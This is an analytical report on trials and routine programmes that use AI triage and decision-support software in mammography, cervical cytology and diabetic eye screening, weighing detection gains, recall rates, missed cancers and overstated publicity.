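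Lång and colleagues had also planned to test whether AI-supported reading was superior, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about four of every ten such trials. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. A trial of this kind would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

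Much of the publicity left out the uncertainty in this result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which is the correct difference between 82 and 93 cases, but didn't mention that uncertainty. Allegretto wrote that AI-supported screening "reduces" interval cancers by 12%. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrongly reported "significant decreases". *The Lancet* paper claims only a non-inferior rate. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the 12% nonsignificant while still endorsing AI-supported reading.

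The same caution applies to reports that the remaining interval cancers were less dangerous. The AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89), fewer that were over 20 mm or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Even for the aggressive subtypes, where the gap is widest, the 95% confidence interval ranges from about half as many in the AI group to 8% more.

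Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of what readers miss, because they include cancers that nobody could have seen, which make the two workflows look more alike. If only 31% were visible in retrospect, as in the Swiss review by Subelack and colleagues, readers could have caught about 29 of the control group's 93. The 20% margin allowed about 19 more interval cancers. If readers could have caught all of those, the number of catchable misses would rise by almost two-thirds.

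### Why sensitivity rose

The sensitivity result is more favourable to AI, and this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Screening detected 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of the 355 in the control group (73.8%). Specificity was the same in both groups, so radiologists did not find the additional cancers simply by recalling more healthy women.

But most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the additional detections. Even with 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%. The higher sensitivity is therefore not separate proof that fewer women developed cancer after a negative screen.

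Two randomised groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cases in the AI group. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, about one fewer for every seven extra detections. Some of the difference may be chance, and the rest should be cancers that were still undiscovered in the control group after two years. Many of those would be found at the next screening round, in which case AI-supported reading found them earlier, but some might never have caused symptoms, and both kinds raise the measured sensitivity.

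Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round and whether AI support affects the number of advanced cancers in the longer term. If the extra detections were useful, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find, especially large ones.

### Triage and detection support came together

MASAI tested a package of fewer readers, visible scores, marks on the image and instructions to recall most women with the highest scores. Removing a reader can't by itself increase detection, except perhaps by making the remaining reader more careful, so the increase must have come mainly from the rest of the package. It is impossible to tell from the trial's totals whether triage caused any cancers to be missed, because the marks and scores may have helped radiologists find an even larger number of others.

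Using one reader instead of two may miss some cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, single reading of the whole AI group would have missed about 23 cancers. The actual number was probably smaller, because MASAI kept the second reader for examinations with the scores that accounted for 85% of the detected cancers in the first report.

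Cleanly separating the effect of triage from that of detection support would have taken four groups: double reading with and without support, and triage with and without it. MASAI had only two of these, double reading without support and triage with it, so a hospital that adopted the triage rule but hid the scores and marks from its readers couldn't expect MASAI's results.

The researchers combined the two deliberately, expecting a low score to discourage needless recalls and a high score to make radiologists look harder. Hernström and colleagues think this may partly explain why detection rose much more than in two earlier studies from Sweden and Hungary, where replacing one reader with AI raised it by 4 to 5%. Those studies used different software, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across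 MASAI and two other prospective studies, but advises readers not to use it because the studies addressed different questions.

Lång told Allegretto that the team is running the same software on the control group's exams to compare the two groups at each level of risk, which could separate some of the effects. Both groups had two readers for exams that score 10, so any difference there should reflect the scores, marks and recall instructions. For exams that score 1 to 7, the AI group had one reader and no marks, so a difference would show the effect of removing the second reader and telling the first that the risk is low. This is the part of MASAI closest to triage alone, but the first report had only six detected cancers at those scores, so the comparison could miss a considerable loss in detection. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

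Neither analysis can show what happens when no human reads an exam, because every exam in MASAI had at least one human reader. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Gommers said the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". Leaving exams without a human reader needs separate evidence, such as the Spanish AITIC trial.

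### Criticisms and the researchers' answers

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), but noted that it took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. He added that it did not record race or ethnicity and that two years of follow-up can't show long-term outcomes. He still accepted the 12% reduction as a real, clinically relevant improvement, but the 95% confidence interval doesn't justify that conclusion.

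The researchers acknowledge most of these limits in their papers. On ethnicity, Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the local target population has an immigrant background. Lång and colleagues accept that results will vary with software and equipment, but expect this variation to matter less than differences between radiologists.

That expectation needs checking whenever the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian exams. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update looks like an improvement because it would send more of the cancers that radiologists can find to two readers, but it also changes which exams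 only one radiologist reads. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions against known outcomes.

Radiologists might also rely too heavily on the software. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harm, since the false-positive rate did not change, but they warn that over-reliance could grow once people believe the system is safe. The unchanged rate is only weak evidence that radiologists don't trust low scores too much, because that error would lead to missed cancers rather than false positives.

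### Other randomised trials

Norway is running the trial most likely to isolate the effect of triage. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two parts, both using the Transpara software. In AIMS 1, one radiologist reads low-risk exams and two read the rest. They can see the AI results only if an exam goes to consensus discussion. The software also scores the control group's exams, but the researchers won't see those results until data collection ends. Recruitment began in November 2024, and the institute hoped to reach its target of about 140,000 women during 2026. AIMS 2 shows radiologists the results from the start, as MASAI did, and should include about 40,000 women. It was planned to start in the first half of 2026. The two parts use different hospitals and thresholds, so comparing them will be less reliable than comparing randomised groups within one trial.

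The British EDITH trial is much larger. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms for 660,000 women: ordinary double reading, AI in place of the second reader, and AI triage to one or two readers. Around 30 centres will each use one of several AI tools, assigned at random, so the results won't depend on a single product. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch on 23 November 2026, with enrolment to last three years. The first analysis will cover only cancer detection and recalls. A later one, after more than three years of follow-up, will cover interval cancers, so EDITH is unlikely to show what triage misses before the early 2030s.

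In the United States, UC Davis Health (2025) announced PRISM, a $16 million trial of whether AI helps radiologists interpret mammograms more accurately. It focuses on detection support rather than triage. None of these trials has reported results yet.

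## Paired trials in which the machine removes exams from human view

The Spanish study AITIC (Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Program in Córdoba) was a paired trial, meaning that the same exams went through two workflows. In one, two radiologists read every exam, so no woman lost the usual double reading. In the other, software filed low-risk exams as normal without a radiologist reading them. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

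### The Córdoba trial

The trial ran from March 2022 to January 2024 and included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 17,333 of them had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. The trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms of cancer, according to its registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

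The AI workflow used Transpara 1.7, as MASAI did. The software classified exams with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. In the standard workflow, two radiologists read every exam independently and without software. The table compares the results. Its recall counts are calculated from the share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis.

| | Standard double reading | AI workflow |
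|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | about 1,500 (4.8%) | about 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI workflow cut readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). It also recalled 14.8% more women.

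### How detection rose with two-thirds of the exams unread

Removing exams from human view can only reduce the number of cancers found, so the rise in detection must have come from the exams that radiologists still read. Because the same women went through both workflows, we can sort the 252 cancers found in the trial by who found them and where.

| | In the 11,384 exams read in both workflows | In the 19,917 exams the software filed | Total |
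|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both workflows | 174 | 0 | 174 |
| Found only by standard reading | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Found only by the AI workflow | 54 | 0 | 54 |

In the exams that scored 8 to 10, radiologists found 228 cancers with the software's help and 187 without it. The 41 extra detections more than offset the 11 cancers in the filed exams.

The software's scores and marks probably account for much of the gain. The filter may also have helped by making cancer more common in the exams left to read, as Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggested it might. About one in 47 of those exams contained a cancer that either workflow found, compared with one in 124 of all exams. AITIC can't separate the two effects, because the radiologists had the software's help only on exams the filter had left for them to read.

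As in MASAI, the higher detection rate doesn't show that the triage itself is harmless. A programme could give its radiologists the same software and still have them read every exam. They might then still find the 41 additional cancers, along with some of the 11 that the filter missed, though a radiologist who saw a low score might dismiss a faint finding.

A programme with that option should weigh the reading time the filter saves against only the 11 cancers. The AI workflow needed 39,834 fewer readings. At one minute per reading, that saved about 60 hours of radiologists' time per cancer lost. In the Norwegian replay of a million exams, the filter that discarded 70% of them saved about 220 hours per cancer lost.

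The results also differed between the two types of imaging. The table combines the published rates with the location of the 11 lost cancers. The figures marked "about" are estimates because the rates are rounded.

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Exams filed unread | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Cancers lost in the filed exams | 2 | 9 |
| Cancers gained in the exams still read | about 30 | about 11 |
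| Net change in cancers found | about +28 | about +2 |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | little change |

The trial's abstract describes detection in tomosynthesis as stable because the filter lost nearly as many cancers as the software helped radiologists find. One possible reason is that radiologists already see more in tomosynthesis, so the software helps them find fewer additional cancers and the filter removes more that they would have found themselves. If the filter were equally safe with both types of image, nine or more of the 11 cancers would be in tomosynthesis exams by chance only about 2% of the time. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should not assume it would get the 15% increase in detection.

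### The 11 cancers in unread exams

The 11 cancers made up 5.6% of the 198 that standard reading found. Bergan and colleagues found a lower share, 3.1%, when they replayed Norwegian mammograms with the same cut-off, but 11 cases are too few to establish a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the Spanish figure runs from about 3% to 10%.

Most of the 11 cancers were subtle. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that ten of the 11 (91%) had been detected by only one of the two standard readers. The Spanish programme found these cancers because it had two independent readers and let either one order a recall. A programme that sends disagreements to a panel might have dismissed some of them.

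The same detail allows a rough comparison between removing exams and having one person read them. One randomly chosen reader for each filed exam would have caught about half of the ten cancers that only one person noticed, plus the one that both noticed. The programme would then have lost about five cancers instead of 11, but it would have needed 19,917 more readings. This assumes that a lone reader who knows the score is low reads as carefully as the radiologists in the standard workflow.

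On a like-for-like comparison, the AI workflow with Transpara missed fewer cancers than standard reading, 24 against 54. ScreenPoint Medical instead compared 11 with 54. The 54 include every cancer that only the AI workflow found, but the 11 leave out another 13 that the AI workflow missed. Radiologists had read the exams with those 13 cancers, with the software's help, and had not recalled the women.

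### The recall test

Elías-Cabot and colleagues wanted to show that the AI workflow was no worse than standard reading on both detection and recall. They set a relative non-inferiority margin of 5%, so the recall rate could rise from 4.8% to about 5.0%, but it rose to 5.5%.

Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that recall had achieved non-inferiority, but the trial's own abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reprinted in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), states that the recall rate "was not noninferior". The abstract's numbers confirm this, since the 95% confidence interval for the relative increase in recall runs from 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above the 5% margin. That margin was relative to the standard recall rate, so it can't be compared directly with the absolute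 increase of 0.7 percentage points.

Filtering alone can only reduce recalls, since nobody recalls a woman whose exam the software removes from human review. The whole increase therefore came from radiologists recalling more of the women whose exams they read with the software's help. About 220 more women were recalled for tests, and about 190 of them did not have cancer. In MASAI, nearly all the additional women recalled had cancer.

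If each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, as in the Norwegian estimate, the additional recalls would take about 220 hours. At a minute per exam, the AI workflow saved about 660 hours of reading, so follow-up would take up roughly a third of the saving. The remaining reduction in work is still large, but considerably less than 63.6%.

### What pairing reveals and what it hides

A paired trial identifies the individual cases that each workflow misses, whereas a randomised trial gives only a total for each of two groups of women. AITIC's researchers could examine the 11 exams with cancers that the filter missed, see what the software had overlooked, and check whether a lower threshold would have kept those exams in human review.

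Pairing also makes a small trial more informative. If 198 cancers were found in one group of 31,301 women and 228 in a separate group of the same size, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.15), because the groups might have contained different numbers of cancers to begin with. AITIC tested both workflows on the same cancers, so the comparison depends only on the 78 that one workflow found and the other missed. A split of 54 to 24 is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

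The design also fixes a weakness of replays. In the Norwegian archive, nobody had followed up exams that only the software flagged. In Córdoba, women flagged only by the AI workflow had further tests, and 54 of them had cancer.

But radiologists still read the exams that the software had filtered out, so doctors diagnosed the 11 women among them. In a programme that relied on the filter, these women might have waited up to two years, or longer, for a diagnosis. Because they didn't experience that delay, AITIC can show how many errors the filter made, but not how much larger the tumours would have grown or whether later treatment would have worked as well.

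For the same reason, the trial can't use interval cancers to compare the workflows' safety. A cancer that either workflow found could not become an interval cancer. Both workflows must have missed any cancer that appeared later, so it would count equally against each. Interval cancers would still be worth tracing, because they would show how many more of the filed exams came from women who had cancer.

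The trial also does not establish how much the 30 additional cancers matter. OncoDaily reports that the AI workflow found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers. Combined with the total counts, those percentages imply that about 14 of the 30 were in situ. The invasive cancers included a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours. Some of the gain could be overdiagnosis, as in MASAI, but AITIC has no separate control group to compare at later screening rounds.

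Paired trials also lack a full count of the cancers present. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish paired trial in which software took the place of a reader, one workflow detected all 269 cancers, AuntMinnie reported. The score was perfect because the researchers counted only cancers that a person or the software had flagged at screening. AITIC has the same limitation, so its results can't be used to calculate what share of all cancers either workflow found.

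Finally, radiologists may behave differently when they know that others are reading the same exams. AITIC was an open-label trial, meaning that the researchers did not conceal which method was in use. A radiologist in the AI workflow could expect a colleague in the standard workflow to catch a missed cancer. That expectation might make the radiologist less careful, and researchers couldn't detect the effect from the paired results alone.

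### Cervical smears and "no further review"

Laboratories began letting machines remove medical images from human view long before AITIC. In cervical screening, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker searches a slide of them under a microscope for precancerous changes, which doctors can treat before they become cancer. Most slides contain nothing abnormal.

In September 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the AutoPap machine to recheck slides that people had read. Its maker, NeoPath, then sought permission for the machine to screen slides first and clear some without human review. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the FDA's advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading. NeoPath then supplied such studies. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA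 Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap reduced both missed abnormalities and false alarms.

The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. According to its record, reproduced in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it successfully processed as needing no further review, which removed them from human reading. The machine also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk".

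ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, states that neither the software's American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use, and that doctors should not base decisions solely on the software's analysis.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a large English trial of automation-assisted cervical screening, analysed samples collected from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. It randomly assigned a third of the slides to manual reading alone. The other 48,271 were read both manually and with automation, and the worse of the two results decided the woman's care. As in AITIC, each method could therefore catch what the other missed.

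The trial tested two automated systems that picked out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells and showed them to a laboratory worker, who no longer had to search the whole slide. One system, FocalPoint, was a successor to AutoPap and could also mark entire slides as needing no further review.

Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, leading to 92 diagnoses of moderate or worse precancerous change, or cancer, for every 100 from manual reading. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 95 diagnoses per 100, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. For severe precancerous change or cancer, the loss was 5%. Workers got through 60 to 80% more slides a day with automation, but each diagnosis cost almost the same, at £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without.

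In most of the misses, the machine had presented the abnormal cells but the worker had not recognised them as abnormal. Workers also said that the automated method was more monotonous and that they preferred manual reading. In Córdoba, by contrast, people found more cancers when they read with the software. Whether machine assistance improves human reading evidently depends on the system and the task, so a programme can't count on that improvement to make up for what a filter misses.

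The "no further review" category did better. FocalPoint put 22% of slides in it, and those slides accounted for 3.1% of the detected cases of moderate or worse change. Removing 22% of slides at random would have lost about 22% of the cases, seven times as many. Transpara's filter in Córdoba removed 63.6% of exams and lost 5.6% of detected cancers, where random removal would have lost 11 times as many.

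Kitchener and colleagues called the category "very reliable", and more so for routine screening slides. They thought it could save staff time even if laboratories kept a rapid manual check for quality control. A loss of 3.1% is easier to accept in cervical screening than in breast screening, because most of the missed cases are precancerous changes that usually take years to become cancer, if they ever do, and the next smear may find them.

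MAVARIC's manual-only group also provides a check that AITIC lacks. Doctors diagnosed moderate or worse change in 1.5% of women whose slides were read twice and 1.6% of women whose slides were read once, although two readings should find at least as many abnormalities as one. The difference may well be chance (p = 0.10), but it is also what we would expect if workers took less care when a second reading would follow. In that case, the manual readings in the paired group would be a weaker standard than ordinary practice, and automation would look better against them than it should.

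Kitchener and colleagues concluded that there was not enough reason to recommend automation, despite the good results for "no further review". England's screening programme later stopped having people read most slides, but it did so by using a virus test, not a machine's judgement of the same image a person would have read. Since the end of 2019, its laboratories have tested each sample for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and staff examine the cells under a microscope only if the test is positive.

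## Triage in routine screening programmes

MASAI and AITIC had fixed rules for which exams went through which workflow. Some screening programmes have adopted triage software in normal service and published the results. These studies cover more women and radiologists than the trials, and they show how people use the software when they can choose. But without random assignment, something other than the software may explain a difference in results.

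### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the largest of these studies. PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's national programme between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the 119 radiologists read each exam independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus discussion followed.

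Vara, whose software was used in the Norwegian replay of a million exams, supplied a viewer with AI support. For each exam, radiologists chose between it and their usual viewer. An exam counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through Vara's viewer, and towards the control group otherwise. Both readers used Vara's viewer for only 41% of the women in the AI group.

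The software tagged 56.7% of all exams as "normal" and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read such an exam without help. If the radiologist passed it as unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked and a request to look again. Two people still read every exam, so the tag could only change how they read, and PRAIM did not test reduced reading or removal from reading.

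Vara funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three of the authors work for the company. The researchers have published their anonymised data and code, so others can check the analysis.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found | 1,679 | 1,202 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
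| Recalls per 1,000 women, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This group had one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, made up of about 0.6 in situ and 0.4 invasive cancers. Chance could explain the increase in invasive cancers. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI, where small invasive tumours made up most of the increase.

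The safety net appears to account for much of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be too strong, because the alert appeared whenever one reader marked a suspicious exam as normal, and the other reader may already have flagged the same exam. We also do not know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

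### Why the analysis plan had to change

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read all the tagged exams in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once, and because annotations did not transfer well between viewers, which made consensus discussions awkward.

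This habit gave the AI group a larger share of low-risk exams: 59.4% had the tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The raw comparison therefore made the software look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the problem from radiologists during data collection and abandoned their original analysis plan.

Comparing exams with the same tag reduces the distortion. Among exams without the tag, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. If both groups had contained the same share of tagged exams, their overall rates would have been about 6.9 and 5.6 per 1,000.

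Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for which pair of radiologists had read each exam. Their method gives the most weight to pairs who used Vara's viewer for some exams and their usual one for others, so it mostly compares exams read by the same people. The result therefore provides little evidence about radiologists who always or never chose the software.

The recall result depends heavily on this adjustment. In the raw counts, the recall rate was higher in the AI group both among tagged exams (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8) and among the others (91.6, compared with 69.9). Accounting for the tag therefore cannot explain why the adjusted rate is slightly lower in the AI group. The reversal must come from accounting for the radiologists, presumably because the pairs who used the software most also tended to recall more women.

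As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on a pretend intervention that should have had no effect. They found a reassuringly small difference of 0.8% in detection, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.9% lower to 11.6% higher. The test could therefore have missed a bias of around 10%, which is more than half of the reported gain. The detection result also held when they adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, so the software probably helped, but the size of the benefit is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

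### What readers did with the "normal" tag

The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams, 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. The researchers could measure times only in the AI group, so these figures don't show how much the tag itself sped up reading. Tagged exams are easier, and radiologists might have read them quickly without being told they were normal.

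The number of cancers found in tagged exams is more informative. There were 20 in the AI group and 25 in the control group, although the AI group had far more tagged exams. The rates below are the paper's counts divided by the number of tagged exams, without adjusting for who read the exams.

| Per 1,000 exams tagged normal | AI group (154,891 exams) | Control group (107,164 exams) |
|---|---|---|
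| Sent to consensus discussion | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsied | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in tagged exams at just over half the control group's rate. At the control rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. With so few cases, the difference has borderline statistical significance (p is between about 0.04 and 0.07, depending on the test) and may be due to chance.

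If the difference is real, readers may have looked less carefully because the software had tagged an exam as normal. Experiments on reader bias test this more directly. PRAIM's own counts partly contradict this explanation, because readers in the AI group sent tagged exams to discussion about as often as the control group did and recalled slightly more of the women. They might still have missed faint cancers while recalling women with harmless findings.

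Viewer-switching is another possible explanation. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged exam had good reason to open it in the usual software, which had better tools and shared annotations. If neither reader then submitted a report through Vara's viewer, the exam and any cancer found in it counted towards the control group. The groups also differed in their radiologists and sites, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, so the tag may not have been applied in exactly the same way throughout.

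The doubt matters because the researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. As in AITIC, the detection figure combines the gains from helping readers with the losses from the filter. The filter would have missed the 20 cancers that people found in the tagged exams, or 1.2% of the AI group's total. But if the tag had already made readers less vigilant, the true loss would be closer to the 36 cancers expected at the control group's rate, or about 2%.

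Vara's *PRAIM*, the company's own account of the study, presents leaving these exams unread as "a practical path forward". Alexander Katalinic, the paper's senior author, was more cautious, telling Inside Precision Medicine that software should be able to replace at least one of the two readers, although perhaps only for exams tagged normal. Replacing one reader would reduce human reading without eliminating it.

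PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which is long enough to confirm cancers found at screening but not to count interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to study interval cancers after two to three years but do not appear to have published the results by October 2026.

### Denmark before and after

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, went further than the German sites and dropped the second reader for low-scoring exams. Since it introduced Transpara on 18 November 2021, one radiologist has read those exams and two have read the rest with the software's help. The programme first counted scores up to 5 as low, then raised the limit to 7 in May 2022. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* says that a radiologist always makes the final decision.

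In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened in the year or so before AI was introduced with those screened in the 11 months after.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found | 423 (0.70%) | 480 (0.82%) |
| Women recalled | 1,875 (3.09%) | 1,430 (2.46%) |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
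| Median time since last screen | 845 days | 993 days |

One radiologist read about two-thirds of the exams alone, which cut the number of readings by 33.5%. Fewer recalls should also have saved time. Vejborg (2026) estimates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that examining one recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 readings. Vejborg heads the programme and co-wrote the study.

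The last row of the table shows a serious problem with the comparison. Women in the AI period had waited about 18% longer since their last screen, giving more cancers time to develop, and detection also rose by about 18%. If the number of detectable cancers grew in proportion to the waiting time, the delay could explain the whole increase.

Vejborg's slides address this by comparing women who had waited equally long.

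| Years since last screen | Cancers found before AI | Cancers found with AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00–2.33 | 0.73% | 1.03% | 0.25 |
| 2.33–2.66 | 0.64% | 0.96% | 0.002 |
| 2.66–3.00 | 0.66% | 0.77% | 0.74 |

Detection was higher with AI in all three groups, and before AI it did not rise with waiting time. Both facts suggest the delay isn't the whole explanation. But most women in the AI period fall in the last row, and very few in the earlier period had waited that long. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.66% runs from 0.08% to 1.25%, so this row provides almost no information about the typical woman screened with AI.

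The drop in recalls also depends on the baseline. According to Vejborg, the region recalled 2.5% of women in its previous screening round, between 2018 and 2020. The rate with AI was almost the same, at 2.46%. The 3.09% just before the programme introduced AI was unusually high. The programme had given priority to women with a history of breast cancer, which might explain the high rate, but these women made up about the same share of those screened before and after AI was introduced. The software may therefore have lowered recalls, but a comparison with a single, unusual year can't establish by how much.

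Interval cancers would show whether removing a reader did harm. Denmark's national quality database tracks them for each screening round, but Vejborg's 2026 slides, from more than four years after the software's introduction, still list interval-cancer data as the next step. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, another comparison of screening results across years, states that no study has yet shown that AI-supported screening improves survival.

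### A count that needs no control group

A programme can avoid the confounding that affects comparisons between groups by counting the cancers its radiologists find in low-scoring exams. Up to the end of 2022, single readers in the Danish programme read 53,438 such exams, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. Vejborg reports that all 14 were new or had changed since the previous exam. Unlike the radiologists, the software could not see the earlier images, a weakness that Koch and colleagues also found in Norway.

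If the programme had removed these exams from reading, it would have missed those 14 cancers at that screen. Equivalent counts from other studies are similar, even though the software and thresholds differ.

| Study | Share of exams scored low | Human readers of those exams | Cancers they found per 1,000 low-scoring exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, replay of a million exams | 70% | 2 | 0.15 |
| PRAIM, both groups | 57% | 2 | 0.17 |
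| AITIC, mammography | 62% | 2 | about 0.19 |
| MASAI, first report | 76% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Denmark | 67% | 1 | 0.26 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | 66% | 2 | about 1.0 |

For ordinary mammography, people found one cancer in roughly every 4,000 to 7,000 exams that the software rated low. The results were similar across a replay, two trials and two routine programmes, which together give stronger evidence than any single study of how many cancers would be missed if people stopped reading these exams. The AITIC mammography figure, however, rests on only two cancers.

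The counts are still minimum estimates because they leave out cancers that readers overlooked, and readers may overlook more when they know an exam scored low. A programme can avoid this second problem by hiding the scores from readers for a while, as the first part of Norway's AIMS trial does.

### Scotland's eye screening, where no one looks

Scotland has excluded some eye photographs from human review in routine screening for more than a decade, which none of the breast screening programmes described so far has done with its exams. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which may cause blindness but has no symptoms at first. Scotland has therefore invited people with diabetes for regular eye photographs since 2003.

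According to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020), the programme introduced an "autograder" in 2012 to read all the images. It classes the images of about 40% of patients as lowest risk, and these patients need no further grading and return in one or two years. People grade the images of everyone else.

The autograder, iGradingM, first checks that a photograph is clear enough to judge, then looks for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of damage. According to Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston (2015) in *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*, trained optometrists or nurses then grade the images that may show disease, and eye specialists make the final decision about anyone who may need hospital care. Trainees also grade some images at the autograder's level as practice.

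Before adopting the software, Scotland's screening authorities asked for an audit on ordinary patients from other centres. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that researchers ran the software on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients, all already graded by people, and that it performed as well as in an earlier study. Like the replays in mammography, the audit used past images, but it came before adoption and covered centres where the developers had not yet shown that the software worked.

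The programme has continued to check the software in service. WHO describes continuous internal checks and a twice-yearly test of up to 100 images, which both the human graders and the autograder take. The test would quickly expose a serious fault, such as a failure after a camera upgrade, but it can't measure rare misses. Even if 50 of the 100 images showed disease serious enough for referral, software that missed 3% of such cases would have about a one-in-five chance of catching all 50.

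Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) sets out the current national standards. It requires staff to take part in external checks, and it requires health boards to buy and maintain grading software to national specifications. It gives no figure for how much disease the software may miss. It also tells patients that their results have been "reviewed and assessed by appropriately trained staff", which is hard to reconcile with a programme in which software alone clears about 40% of patients.

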